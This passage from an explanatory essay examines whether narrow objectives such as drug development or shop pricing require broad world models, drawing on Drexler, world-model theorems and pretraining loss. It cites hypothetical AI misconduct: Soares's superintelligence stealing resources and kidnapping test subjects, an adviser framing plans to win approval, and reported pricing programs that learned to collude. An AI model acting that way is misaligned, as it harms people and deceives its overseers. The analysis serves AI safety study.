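patients. If $\sigma$ is 250 mL and the drug improves breathing by 100 mL, 98 patients per group are enough. If the true improvement is 50 mL, each group needs about 390. Someone who overestimates the benefit by a factor of two will therefore recruit a quarter of the patients required. The designer also has to predict how many patients will drop out, which hospitals can find enough of them, and what evidence the regulator will accept.

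Choosing the dose is difficult too. *ALOFT-IPF* (Johnson, 2026) describes a Phase 3 trial of admilparant, a rival drug from Bristol Myers Squibb for the same lung disease, with about 1,255 patients. The 60 mg dose beat the placebo after a year, but the 120 mg dose missed statistical significance. By the binding formula, more drug always occupies more of the target, so a model of binding alone would not have predicted the weaker result at the higher dose. The October announcement gave no effect sizes, so that result might come from side effects, chance or something else.

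Insilico has a program, inClinico, that forecasts trial outcomes, but people made the main decisions about rentosertib's trials. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reported in June 2025 that the company would skip Phase 2b, normally a larger test of the dose, and go straight to Phase 3 in China. It was preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong at the time, according to the same report. Zuojun Xu of Peking Union Medical College Hospital leads the Phase 3 trial, which is due to enroll 320 patients and last 52 weeks. Insilico announced on September 9, 2026 that it had dosed the first patient. The company calls this the world's first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI, but IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* notes that an AI-engineered antibody from Generate:Biomedicines entered Phase 3 in December 2025.

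If rentosertib wins approval, its sales will depend partly on a rival drug, admilparant. If admilparant reaches doctors first, Insilico will have to persuade them to switch their patients or prescribe both drugs. News from other companies can also end a project early. *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that the AI company Exscientia stopped one program after a competitor's data suggested it would have limited effect. Sun and colleagues add that companies often drop duplicate drugs when they merge, which no model of biology could predict. They also say AI tools now help companies forecast patients' needs and market trends.

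The goals of treating patients and selling drugs can even conflict, as in Javorsky's example of a new antibiotic. Patients take it only while they have an infection, and doctors hold it in reserve so that bacteria don't become resistant. The drug may therefore work very well in trials but earn too little for a company to take it through approval. A system scored on treatment might design such a drug even though no company will make it, while one scored on sales would do best to avoid it.

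### A superintelligence told to cure cancer

In *The Value Learning Problem*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) considers a much larger medical goal than designing one drug. He imagines asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer without harming the patient. In a passage Drexler quotes, Soares warns that this instruction doesn't rule out stealing resources, covering the planet's living space with robotic laboratories, or kidnapping people as test subjects.

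These actions could help because research uses money, laboratories and volunteers. The instruction protects only the patient, so a system whose only goal is to follow it has no reason to spare other people. But the system is superintelligent from the start, like Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, so the example doesn't show whether curing cancer requires a broad world model.

Drexler replied that developers are unlikely to treat all of cancer research as one task for one system. The work includes developing laboratory techniques, modeling cells, reviewing proposals, allocating money and treating patients. Different AI systems could do different jobs, and a program that models proteins has no reason or means to kidnap anyone. Law and ethical rules require human oversight wherever patients are involved, so Drexler counts that oversight as part of the task. AI could make oversight more effective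 by explaining what a research plan would mean for people and pointing overseers to the parts most likely to concern them.

The development of rentosertib fits this description fairly well. Insilico has separate programs for ranking targets, generating molecules and forecasting trials. Chemists test the molecules, hospitals treat the patients, and regulators will judge the results.

### What gets lost between tasks

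Dividing the work can produce a worse drug, because the best answer to one task can be a poor starting point for the next. For example, if a drug's effect is its blocking strength multiplied by the share of the dose that reaches the diseased organ, the strongest blocker can have less effect than a weaker one that reaches the organ in a larger share.

| Molecule | Blocking strength | Share that reaches the organ | Effect |
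|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| B | 40 | 50% | 20 |

A team scored on how strongly a molecule blocks its target will choose molecule A over molecule B and hand A to the later teams. Those teams never receive B, and they can't make A work as well as B, no matter how good they are.

Sun and colleagues think the drug industry often makes this mistake. Developers optimize a drug's potency, then use its concentration in the blood to estimate how much reaches the diseased tissue, though the two can differ greatly. A potent drug that mostly goes to other tissues needs a high dose and may be toxic, while developers overlook a less potent drug that collects in the diseased tissue. This plausibly explains some drug failures, but nobody has measured how many.

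Sometimes one extra number can fix the problem. Developers of brain drugs already check early whether a molecule can get into the brain, and chemists can use the answer without knowing neurology. But someone has to realize that the number matters, which is harder when the mistake is in the choice of target. Sun and colleagues mention successful drugs that turned out to act on a different target from the one their developers had in mind. Improving such a drug's binding to the intended target could make the drug worse, and predictions of binding alone would not reveal this.

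### Does the coordinator need the whole picture?

Someone also has to decide which projects to fund. Drexler writes that this requires weighing each proposal's costs and benefits to human beings as well as its technical merits, which sounds like a job for a broad world model. But a coordinator can sometimes rely on specialists' summaries, as Hayek's tin users rely on prices. Suppose biologists give a drug a 30% chance of working, and trial experts give it an 80% chance of approval if it works. It would then be worth $2 billion, and development costs $400 million. The expected profit is

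$$0.3 \times 0.8 \times \$2{,}000\text{ million} - \$400\text{ million} = \$80\text{ million}.$$

The coordinator can approve the project without knowing what a protein is.

This works for a yes-or-no decision on a finished plan, but making the plan is harder because the choices affect one another. A higher dose might help the lungs more but harm the liver, causing more patients to leave the trial and making doctors reluctant to prescribe the drug. With five doses, four groups of patients, three trial lengths and two measures of success, there are 120 possible plans. Specialists could perhaps estimate the results of each, but a real project has far more options. The coordinator needs to know enough about every subject to choose which plans to ask about.

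The division Drexler describes spreads much of the broad model across many systems, but whoever coordinates them still benefits from knowing something about everything. At present the coordinators are mostly people. Drexler expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority, because an AI that could make excellent strategic decisions could also suggest excellent options for people to choose from. But to suggest excellent options for a drug, the AI has to predict how patients, regulators and rivals would respond to each one, so it has the broad model even though an executive makes the choice.

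An adviser that can predict people's concerns could also learn which descriptions of a plan will win their approval. To prevent this, Drexler proposes scoring advice on how well things would go if people followed it, without rewarding the adviser for getting them to follow it. He acknowledges that competition may still favor systems whose proposals are misleadingly attractive.

None of this contradicts Drexler's main argument, because he doesn't think an AI has to be ignorant to be safe. (A later section covers MIRI's discussion of an AI that knows only medicine.) He would divide the work so that each system has a bounded task and people control the money, laboratories and patients. That answers the kidnapping example well, as long as people really have that control. But it gives us much less reason to expect that the AI systems running medical research will know only about medicine.

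### Data, patients and money

In *AI vs Cancer*, Javorsky (2026) challenges the promise that superintelligence will cure cancer, arguing that research lacks good data and sensible incentives more than it lacks intelligence. She says in her interview that there are already more scientists than laboratories can support. By some estimates, medical knowledge now doubles every 73 days, compared with every 50 years in the 1950s, but the number of new treatments has stayed flat. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* reports that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, has fallen about 80-fold over six decades.

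Some shortages are hard to overcome by reasoning alone. Javorsky says that more than 90% of the treatments that work in mice fail in people, so researchers need human patients and tumor samples, and AI can't make more of either. Most cancer trials have to follow patients for five or six years. She wants more projects like UK Biobank, which has followed 500,000 people for about two decades, and notes that the United States has no national pool of cancer genetic data and scans.

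A theorem from information theory supports part of her argument. Let $X$ be whether a drug will work and $D$ all the data a system has. Whatever calculation $f$ the system performs on the data,

$$I(X; f(D)) \le I(X; D),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the quantity that set the growth rate of Kelly's gambler. In other words, thinking harder about the data can't produce more information about the drug than the data already contain. If existing records reveal little about whether a treatment will help people, a more intelligent system needs new experiments too.

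The theorem doesn't determine how much of the available information people have already extracted, and there may be a lot left. AlphaFold found patterns in the Protein Data Bank that scientists had missed for decades. Minikel and colleagues found that only 4.8% of the target–disease pairings in active trials had genetic support, although such support more than doubles the chance of success. A more intelligent system might also design trials that reveal more from each patient. The number of medical papers may double without adding much understanding, so it is a poor guide to what greater intelligence could do. In *F Cancer*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agrees with much, though not all, of Javorsky's essay, and especially with its objection to treating technology as the solution to everything.

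If Javorsky is right about the shortages, a system told to cure cancer gains even more from knowing about things other than cancer. Predicting how patients, hospitals and governments respond to requests could help it recruit volunteers and persuade hospitals to share their records, which it couldn't do with only a perfect model of the cell. The same shortages would make the crimes in Soares's example useful to a system without limits, because kidnapping test subjects speeds up research only if there are too few volunteers.

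## When is a broad model strictly required, and when is a narrow one enough?

Broad knowledge can help a system run a shop, negotiate or manage a drug company, but examples like these can't rule out every narrow system that might succeed. A mathematical proof can, because it covers every possible design, and researchers have looked for one since at least 1970. Recent proofs also assume that the system scores within some margin of the best possible, which gives a threshold for success that "maximize profit" lacks.

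### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to change model-making "from optional to compulsory" for anyone who wants to control a complex system. *A straightforward explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* reports that the 1970 paper has more than 1,700 citations and describes that paper's claims as misleading.

A *regulator* is anything that acts to keep outcomes steady, such as a fridge's thermostat. Let $R$ be its action, $S$ the state of the rest of the system, and $Z$ the outcome they produce together. Conant and Ashby count a regulator as optimal if it makes the entropy of $Z$, a measure of how much the outcome varies, as small as possible. They proved that the simplest optimal regulator follows a fixed rule,

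$$R = h(S).$$

Suppose that on a hot day one setting cools the drinks to 4°C and another cools them to 5°C. A thermostat that picks between them at random makes the temperature vary more than one that always picks the setting for whichever temperature is already more common. So an optimal regulator never picks at random between actions that lead to different outcomes. It could still do so between two settings that both give 4°C, but this has no benefit, so the simplest optimal regulator always takes the same action in a given state. Conant and Ashby call this rule a model.

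Few people would call this a model. Wentworth (2021) points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that a regulator that just copies its input would qualify. So would a fridge that stays on one setting all year, if that keeps the drinks at a constant temperature. The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the system's state perfectly, so it never has to infer anything. Low entropy means only that outcomes are steady, so a shop that lost exactly $50 every day would be perfectly regulated. The word "every" in Conant and Ashby's title is also too strong, since they concede that other regulators can do equally well without being models, though they call these unnecessarily complex.

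Researchers in artificial life have built many simple machines that do their tasks with no apparent model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, reconcile these machines with the slogan that every good regulator must have a model by changing what it means to have one. They prove that whenever an agent can keep a system within acceptable limits, an observer can consistently interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about its environment. But these beliefs may be trivial, and they depend on the observer's interpretation as much as on the agent, so the theorem sets no useful minimum on what the agent has to know.

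Wentworth's repair does set a minimum, as the cold-drinks example shows. With the profits given earlier, the high price is better whenever the chance of a hot weekend is above 37.5%. Suppose the shopkeeper studies the forecasts on Monday, sets the price on Friday, and can carry only a short note from one day to the other. The note needs just one word, "high" or "low". Now suppose that other decisions may come up on Friday instead, such as how much ice to order or whether to hire help, each with its own threshold. From the word "high", the shopkeeper can tell that the chance of heat is above 37.5%, but that doesn't settle a decision with a threshold of 60%. With enough different thresholds, the note has to contain the probability itself.

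Wentworth proved a general version under four conditions. The regulator makes optimal decisions, has to carry information from an earlier time to a later one, and stores as little as possible. The information that arrives later determines which decision the regulator faces, and the possible decisions are varied enough that any two different beliefs about the system call for different choices in at least one of them. The stored information must then be equivalent to the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to the system's states.

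A regulator needs a model when it has to make many different decisions, however easy each one is. Running a shop for profit involves many different decisions, but the model only has to cover what those decisions depend on. For example, a hundred decisions that depend only on the weather require a good model of the weather and nothing else.

### One objective, many conditions

Wentworth's regulator faces many decisions in one world. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) instead keeps the decision and objective fixed and changes the world.

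Their agent makes one decision, such as setting a price, and has one score, $U$. Other variables are *upstream* of the score, which means that they affect it directly or through one another. Someone may then interfere with any of these variables, for example by forcing it to a particular value or shifting it by a fixed amount, perhaps only with some probability. The agent learns what has changed but can't practise under the new conditions. After every such change $\sigma$, its policy $\pi_\sigma$ must still come within $\delta$ of the best possible average score:

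$$\mathbb{E}_\sigma[U\mid\pi_\sigma]\;\ge\;\max_\pi\,\mathbb{E}_\sigma[U\mid\pi]-\delta.$$

Richens and Everitt proved that anyone who knew how such an agent would act under every change could reconstruct a causal model of everything that affects its score. The model shows which variables cause which and how likely each value is given its causes. If $\delta$ is zero, the reconstruction is exact, and for small $\delta$ the errors grow in proportion to $\delta$. The theorem holds for almost all problems of this kind. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as when a variable affects how much profits vary but never their average.

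The reconstruction uses tipping points again. Suppose we want to know how likely the shopkeeper thinks a hot weekend is. We ask what they would charge if something forced the weekend to be hot with probability $q$ and otherwise left the weather alone. If the natural chance of heat is $p$, the total chance becomes $q+(1-q)p$. An optimal shopkeeper switches from the low price to the high one when this total reaches 0.375. If the switch comes at $q = 1/6$, then

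$$\tfrac{1}{6}+\tfrac{5}{6}\,p = 0.375,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 0.25.$$

Similar questions about the other variables recover the rest of the model.

This result comes closest to proving that a narrow objective requires a broad model, because the agent has only one objective and the need for a model comes entirely from changing conditions. How broad the model must be depends on what affects the score. Weather, rivals, suppliers and tax law all affect a shop's profit, so a shopkeeper who could price almost perfectly after any change to any of them would have to know how they fit together. A drug's binding strength depends only on physics and chemistry, so the same theorem would require only a model of those.

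Under the theorem's conditions, the shopkeeper also can't rely on reading a rival's posted price instead of knowing the rival's costs. The changes Richens and Everitt consider include hiding something the agent normally sees, so the shopkeeper has to cope even when the rival's window is covered.

Richens and Everitt illustrate the theorem with a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a particular treatment. The doctor has to judge their risks without trial and error. To do this well, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. A medical AI that matched the doctor would need the same knowledge.

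They also proved a converse, that an accurate causal model is sufficient for doing well at *any* objective that depends on the same variables. So if a system pursuing only profit learned how regulators respond to prices, it could use that knowledge for other goals too.

But the theorem assumes an agent that can cope with every possible change to every variable, which no shop has to do. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent coping with fewer changes would still reveal some causal knowledge, but they don't calculate how much. Their agent also can't learn from experience after a change, so the theorem doesn't apply to the monopolist who raises the price a little each week until profit stops growing.

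The result also doesn't apply to a shop whose rival reacts to its prices, because the proof assumes that the decision doesn't affect the upstream variables. Richens and Everitt expected the result to hold without this assumption. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up which, according to its title, extends the result to hold "even under mediation", meaning when decisions affect the score through the environment.

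The theorem shows what an objective requires but doesn't tell us what training will produce. The shop's old ice-cream records weren't enough to determine whether high prices caused high sales or July caused both. An agent with only those records can't learn the right causal model, no matter how useful that model would be, and the theorem implies that the agent can't be robust either.

### Many goals, one environment

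Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the conditions fixed and vary the goals. Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which state it is in. When it takes action $a$ in state $s$, the world moves to state $s'$ with a fixed probability $P_{ss'}(a)$, written $P$ below. The agent can reach any state from any other.

The simplest goal is to be in one of certain states now, at the next step, or eventually. Longer goals string several of these together as subgoals to achieve in order, and a goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* $n$ is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The *failure rate* $\delta$ limits how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent:

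$$P(\text{agent achieves the goal})\;\ge\;(1-\delta)\,\max_\pi P(\pi\text{ achieves the goal}).$$

If the best possible agent achieves a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.5 achieves it at least 40% of the time.

Suppose an agent meets this standard for every goal of depth up to $n$, where $n$ is more than 1. Richens and colleagues proved that its behavior then determines an estimate $\hat P$ of each probability, with an error of at most

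$$|\hat P-P|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If an action works half the time ($P = 0.5$) and $n = 51$, a perfect agent's error is at most 0.10, so the estimate is between 0.40 and 0.60. For an agent with a failure rate of 0.5, the error is at most 0.14. So even an unreliable agent must have a fairly accurate model if it can pursue long sequences of subgoals. Agents can be much worse at modeling rare events. If $P = 0.01$, the bound for a perfect agent is 0.02, twice the probability, so the bound does not require the agent to distinguish a one-in-a-hundred fault from an impossible one.

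The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door, and we want to find out how often it expects the door to open. We let it succeed in either of two ways: press a left button and then have the door open *at most* 20 times in 50 pushes, or press a right button and then have it open *more than* 20 times in 50 pushes. The robot has to choose a button before it touches the door, so its choice shows which result it thinks is more likely. We then repeat the test with 21, 22 and so on in place of 20. A robot that expects the door to open half the time will press the right button until the number reaches about 25, then switch to the left. Dividing 25 by 50 gives the estimate, 0.5. We can recover the whole model by running similar tests for every state and action.

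Richens and colleagues tested a version of this method on agents in a random simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none of them met the theorem's standard. The method still recovered fairly accurate models on average, and the errors shrank at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

In the paper's title, "general" means competent at a great many goals in one given environment. The goals must extend beyond the next step, because an agent that cares only about the next step doesn't need a world model. The theorem doesn't imply that an agent with one narrow goal needs a full model of its environment, or that any agent's model extends beyond that environment. For example, a robot that could carry out any sequence of tasks in a warehouse would have to know how the warehouse works, but not who owns it.

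Coping with new goals also takes less causal knowledge than coping with new conditions. Suppose hot days and high ice-cream sales always occur together. An agent can plan for both if it knows how likely they are to occur together, even if it doesn't know which causes which. But if someone cuts off the supply of ice cream, the agent has to know that this won't make the weather colder.

### Agents that see less or fail more

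Three papers from 2026 relax these assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided their failure rate is below 0.5. It also extends the theorem to agents that can't see everything, and even to agents that see nothing.

A blind robot can still succeed at the either-or goals because they have no time limit. If it wanders at random for long enough, it will push the door the necessary number of times. Only its choice of first button matters, and to choose well it has to know how often the door opens. Cifuentes notes that the result fails if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, because a blind agent's choices then don't affect whether it succeeds. The result might also fail if delays counted against the agent. A shop's agent observes the shop's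 bank balance and loses money when it delays, so the blind robot example tells us little about agents that pursue profit.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires an agent to succeed on average over a set of bets about what it will observe, rather than at every goal. To keep its average loss low, the agent must remember whatever the bets depend on. Suppose two customers ask a shop for credit, and one has always repaid while the other never has. A shop that keeps no record of them has to treat them alike and will be wrong about one.

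How much the agent must know depends on the bets. Even-money bets show only whether the agent puts a probability above or below one half, and recovering the probability itself takes bets at many different odds. As Nayebi observes, no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test.

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) abandon the idea of a single guarantee that covers the whole environment. They consider agents whose actions depend only on the goal and the current state. If such an agent is even slightly imperfect, then for any failure rate below 1, there is a goal long enough that the agent fails more often than that. For example, an agent that is 1% less likely than the best agent to get each step right has less than 1% of the best agent's chance of completing 500 steps in a row.

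Lu and colleagues therefore test an agent's knowledge of one transition at a time, using goals whose difficulty depends on that transition alone. For a failure rate below 0.5, the error is at most

$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)}+\frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P).$$

With $P = 0.5$ and $n = 51$, this bound is about 0.01 for a perfect agent, a tenth of the earlier one. But to certify the agent's estimate, the tester must already know the true probability, so the method can't certify knowledge that people don't have. Lu and colleagues give the example of an agent using a website, where success often depends on a single step such as logging in or submitting an order. An agent can succeed even if its model is completely wrong about everything that doesn't affect its task.

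### What one goal needs

Few real goals resemble bets about a sticky door. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, call the goals in the 2025 proof unnatural and start from a single ordinary reward instead. Suppose we know nothing about an environment except that it has $N$ states and $m$ possible actions in each. Someone then tells us which policy is best for one particular reward. Harwood and colleagues proved that we learn exactly

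$$N\log_2 m\ \text{bits}$$

about how the environment works. The figure is the same for every reward that depends on the state, unless all states are equally good.

For an environment with 20 states and five actions, like the one in the 2025 experiments, this comes to about 46 bits. A full model of that environment contains 1,900 separate probabilities, so the best policy for one goal provides about a fortieth of a bit per probability. The proof assumes that the agent sees the state, has no memory and never acts at random. It also measures only the knowledge contained in the finished policy, and finding that policy may take much more.

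*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* explains an older theorem by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd that sets a related limit for a single step of control. Each bit by which a controller reduces the entropy of its environment, beyond what it could achieve blindly, takes at least one bit of information about the environment. The theorem doesn't require that information to be broad. For example, a controller might need 3 bits to tell which of eight equally likely disturbances it has to cancel, whether they are all voltages or come from eight different parts of the economy.

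A model that an agent uses for planning can be partial too, by the principle of value equivalence mentioned earlier. Christopher Grimm and colleagues stated the exact condition in 2020, in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Let $r$ be the immediate reward, $v(s')$ an estimate of the reward that will follow from the next state, and $\gamma$ a discount on the future. A model $\tilde p$ is *value equivalent* to the true environment $p$ if

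$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde p,\pi}\left[r+\gamma v(s')\right]=\mathbb{E}_{p,\pi}\left[r+\gamma v(s')\right]$$

in every state, for every policy $\pi$ and every estimate $v$ that the agent uses.

Suppose rain, sleet and snow are equally likely tomorrow, and each would cut a shop's takings to $100. A model that predicts rain with certainty gets the weather probabilities wrong but still predicts the takings correctly, so it is good enough for setting prices. Adding goals can rule out such a model, as stacking blocks did for the agent in the grid. Grimm and colleagues proved that enough policies and estimates rule out every model except a perfect one. This matches the theorem about general agents, in which an agent needs a full model to pursue many goals but can pursue a few with much less.

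MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, plans with a partial model of this kind. It learned to predict only the reward, the moves it would choose and how well it would do from there, whereas most earlier programs that learned a model from images tried to predict the next screen. Although MuZero wasn't given the rules of the games to plan with, it matched AlphaZero, which had them, at chess and the Japanese game shogi, and slightly surpassed it at Go. It also set a new record on 57 Atari video games. But He, Moerland and Oliehoek later found that MuZero's model was poor at evaluating policies unlike the ones it had trained on, so a model that fits one way of playing may not help much with another.

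### The chess predictions

People have often misjudged how much a task requires. In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry.

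IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It examined around 200 million positions a second and modeled nothing outside chess. Twenty years later, AlphaZero learned to play far better by playing against itself, starting from only the rules.

The predictions were reasonable guesses given what people knew, but they wrongly assumed that any successful player would have to work the way people do. Human masters can examine very few positions, so they need good judgment about which ones matter, and it was natural to think that this judgment drew on their general intelligence. A machine that can examine millions of positions can manage with much cruder judgment.

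In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith cautions that claims of the form "task X needs capability Y" have a poor record. He still argues that planning and a good understanding of the world would be useful for many tasks, which is a claim about what objectives reward. The theorems avoid the problem he describes because they don't depend on anyone's ability to imagine alternative designs. But they apply only when their premises hold, and none of their premises covers an objective like "run a shop well".

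### What chess has and a shop lacks

Chess is a *closed* environment. The board and a few facts about earlier moves determine which moves are legal and who has won, so a program can have a complete model of the rules without knowing about anything else. Molecular binding is nearly as closed, since only the molecules and their surroundings matter. A shop's environment is open, because burst pipes, new taxes or a film that makes a drink popular can all affect its profit.

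The rules of chess also stay the same between training and the match, so whatever worked in training still works. The physics of proteins is just as stable. Richens and Everitt mention research showing that AlphaFold predicts proteins' shapes accurately without improving scientists' understanding of how proteins fold. A predictor can rely on patterns in its data as long as the process that produces them stays the same. Once that process changes, the predictor has to distinguish the patterns that reflect causes from those that don't.

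Plentiful *feedback* helps because experiments can replace predictions. AlphaZero learned chess from about 44 million games against itself, and the pricing programs learned to collude over hundreds of thousands of rounds. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that "the world is its own best model", since a robot that can keep looking at a wall doesn't need to remember where the wall is. But this works only when mistakes do little harm and results arrive quickly. A shop can try a new price on Tuesday and see the effect by Friday, but it can't use trial and error to learn whether a contract will bankrupt it.

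Finally, a narrow model does best when *nobody resists or games the score*. A chess opponent resists, but only by making legal moves, and self-play gives the program practice against good moves. Even so, an opponent can find gaps. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to attack KataGo, a superhuman Go program, and it won more than 97% of the games between them by tricking KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. Human experts could copy the trick without a computer's help. The weakness was in how KataGo played Go, so a better model of Go would remove it, and KataGo wouldn't have to learn anything about people.

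The people who affect a shop's profit have many more options. A customer can invent a hardship, a supplier can lie about a delivery, and a rival can complain to the authorities. If the owner pays the manager a share of recorded sales, the manager's friends can buy goods and return them the following week. Any of these people can cause losses that a model of stock and prices doesn't cover. A fixed rule, like the office shop's procedure for quoting prices, can prevent only some of those losses.

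These conditions are matters of degree, and the same objective can meet them over a weekend but not over a decade. A shop pricing cold drinks for two ordinary days deals with a few familiar causes, quick results and customers who mostly just buy or walk past. Over ten years, it may face a new landlord, a recession and a supermarket next door, each perhaps only once, with no chance to practise.

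## Why do narrow tasks now go to systems with broad knowledge?

Narrow tasks now often go to systems with broad knowledge because adapting one general model to many jobs is usually cheaper than building a separate model for each. A narrow model may be enough to price cold drinks for a weekend, but a shop owner who wants help with this will probably ask a language model that can also discuss contract law and the French Revolution.

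Suppose a general model costs $1 billion to build and $10,000 to adapt to each job, while a specialized model costs $1 million per job. The general model is cheaper overall once the number of jobs exceeds

$$\frac{\$1{,}000{,}000{,}000}{\$1{,}000{,}000-\$10{,}000}\approx 1{,}010.$$

A developer with millions of customers passes that number easily, and each customer pays only a tiny share of the $1 billion. So even if we can work out how much knowledge a task requires, we can't infer how much the system doing it will have. The pricing programs that learned to collude started with an almost empty table. An agent that takes over a shop in 2026 has already trained on a large part of the internet. (The next section takes up Carlsmith's reasons for expecting such systems to understand power as well.)

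### One number, learned from nearly everything

Most of a language model's knowledge comes from *pretraining*, in which the model goes through huge amounts of text and learns to predict each next token, meaning a word or part of a word. The objective is as narrow as profit, since it consists of a single number, the *loss*. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". We show the model the first three words and look up the probability it gave to "chocolate". If that was 20%, the loss for this word is $-\ln 0.2$, or 1.61, and if it was 40%, the loss is 0.92. The overall loss is the average over all $N$ tokens:

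$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}).$$

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that predicting the next word well requires understanding whatever led someone to write it. His example is a detective novel that ends with the detective about to name the murderer. A reader who has followed the clues, motives and alibis can predict the name much better than one who knows only English grammar. The example is a persuasive argument that next-word prediction rewards this understanding, but a weaker one that it requires it, because a model could also beat chance by knowing that novelists rarely pick the most obvious suspect.

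The loss rewards knowledge more evenly than profit does. A fact doesn't help a shopkeeper unless it changes the best price, and the landlord's waiver didn't. But a language model's answer is a set of probabilities, so any fact that changes the right probabilities changes the best answer. On average, learning a fact lowers the best achievable loss by the mutual information between the fact and the next word, given the text so far. Kelly's gambler is in the same position, because the logarithm of his money grows at the rate he receives information.

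Each piece of knowledge may reduce a model's loss very little, though. Suppose an article mentions a flooded tin mine and then reports that the price of tin either "rose" or "fell". A model that has learned nothing about markets assigns each word a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.69. A model that has learned that shortages raise prices assigns "rose" a probability of 90%. If "rose" is correct nine times in ten, this second model's average loss is 0.33. If such a sentence comes up once in a million words, this knowledge lowers the average loss per word by less than 0.0000004. A language model acquires broad knowledge through an enormous number of these small reductions.

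The breadth comes from the text rather than from the form of the objective. A network that learns to predict the next move in records of a board game has the same kind of loss but learns nothing about tin. Developers can also filter subjects out of the training text, which a later section covers. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined model recipes and public text collections from different years. They found that between 2019 and 2025, better data reduced the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for better models. The training runs were small. The newer collections were also cleaner as well as broader, so the factor of 12 doesn't measure breadth alone.

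### Does better prediction bring wider ability?

In November 2026, OpenAI released figures that allow a rough test. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of text. He published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on the same sample of the company's own code, which the models had not trained on.

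Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed loss figures for 13 models at the evaluation organization METR. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token grew by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that improvements in loss have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity.

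But models have also become much more capable without predicting text any better. Lorica points out that GPT-4o and the later o3 had roughly equal losses but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of general capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that the loss hardly changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. The blog doubts the philosopher Toby Ord's suspicion that the shape of the curve is a quirk of measurement, but OpenAI acknowledges that its code sample is small.

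In Raschka's account, which fits both sets of facts, pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the software around it lets it apply what it knows. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, similarly writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

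A falling loss on OpenAI's code shows that the models predict programs better, but it is only indirect evidence of what they know about other subjects, such as customers or courts. Even a loss measured on all kinds of text would be an average, so it wouldn't show which facts a model has learned. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

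### Predicting orbits without gravity

A model can also predict extremely well without learning what we would expect it to learn. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. The network predicted planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. The researchers then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, that force depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

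$$F\propto\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}.$$

The network's forces followed a different nonsensical formula in each of five samples of solar systems, though the task should have been easy for a network that had learned gravity. One formula was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't include distance. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar in networks that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When they trained the networks to reconstruct the board from a list of moves, the reconstructed boards often contained errors but still allowed exactly the right set of next moves. A system that only has to predict legal moves doesn't need to distinguish between two boards with the same legal moves, just as a shop doesn't need to distinguish between rain and snow if both reduce its sales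 by the same amount.

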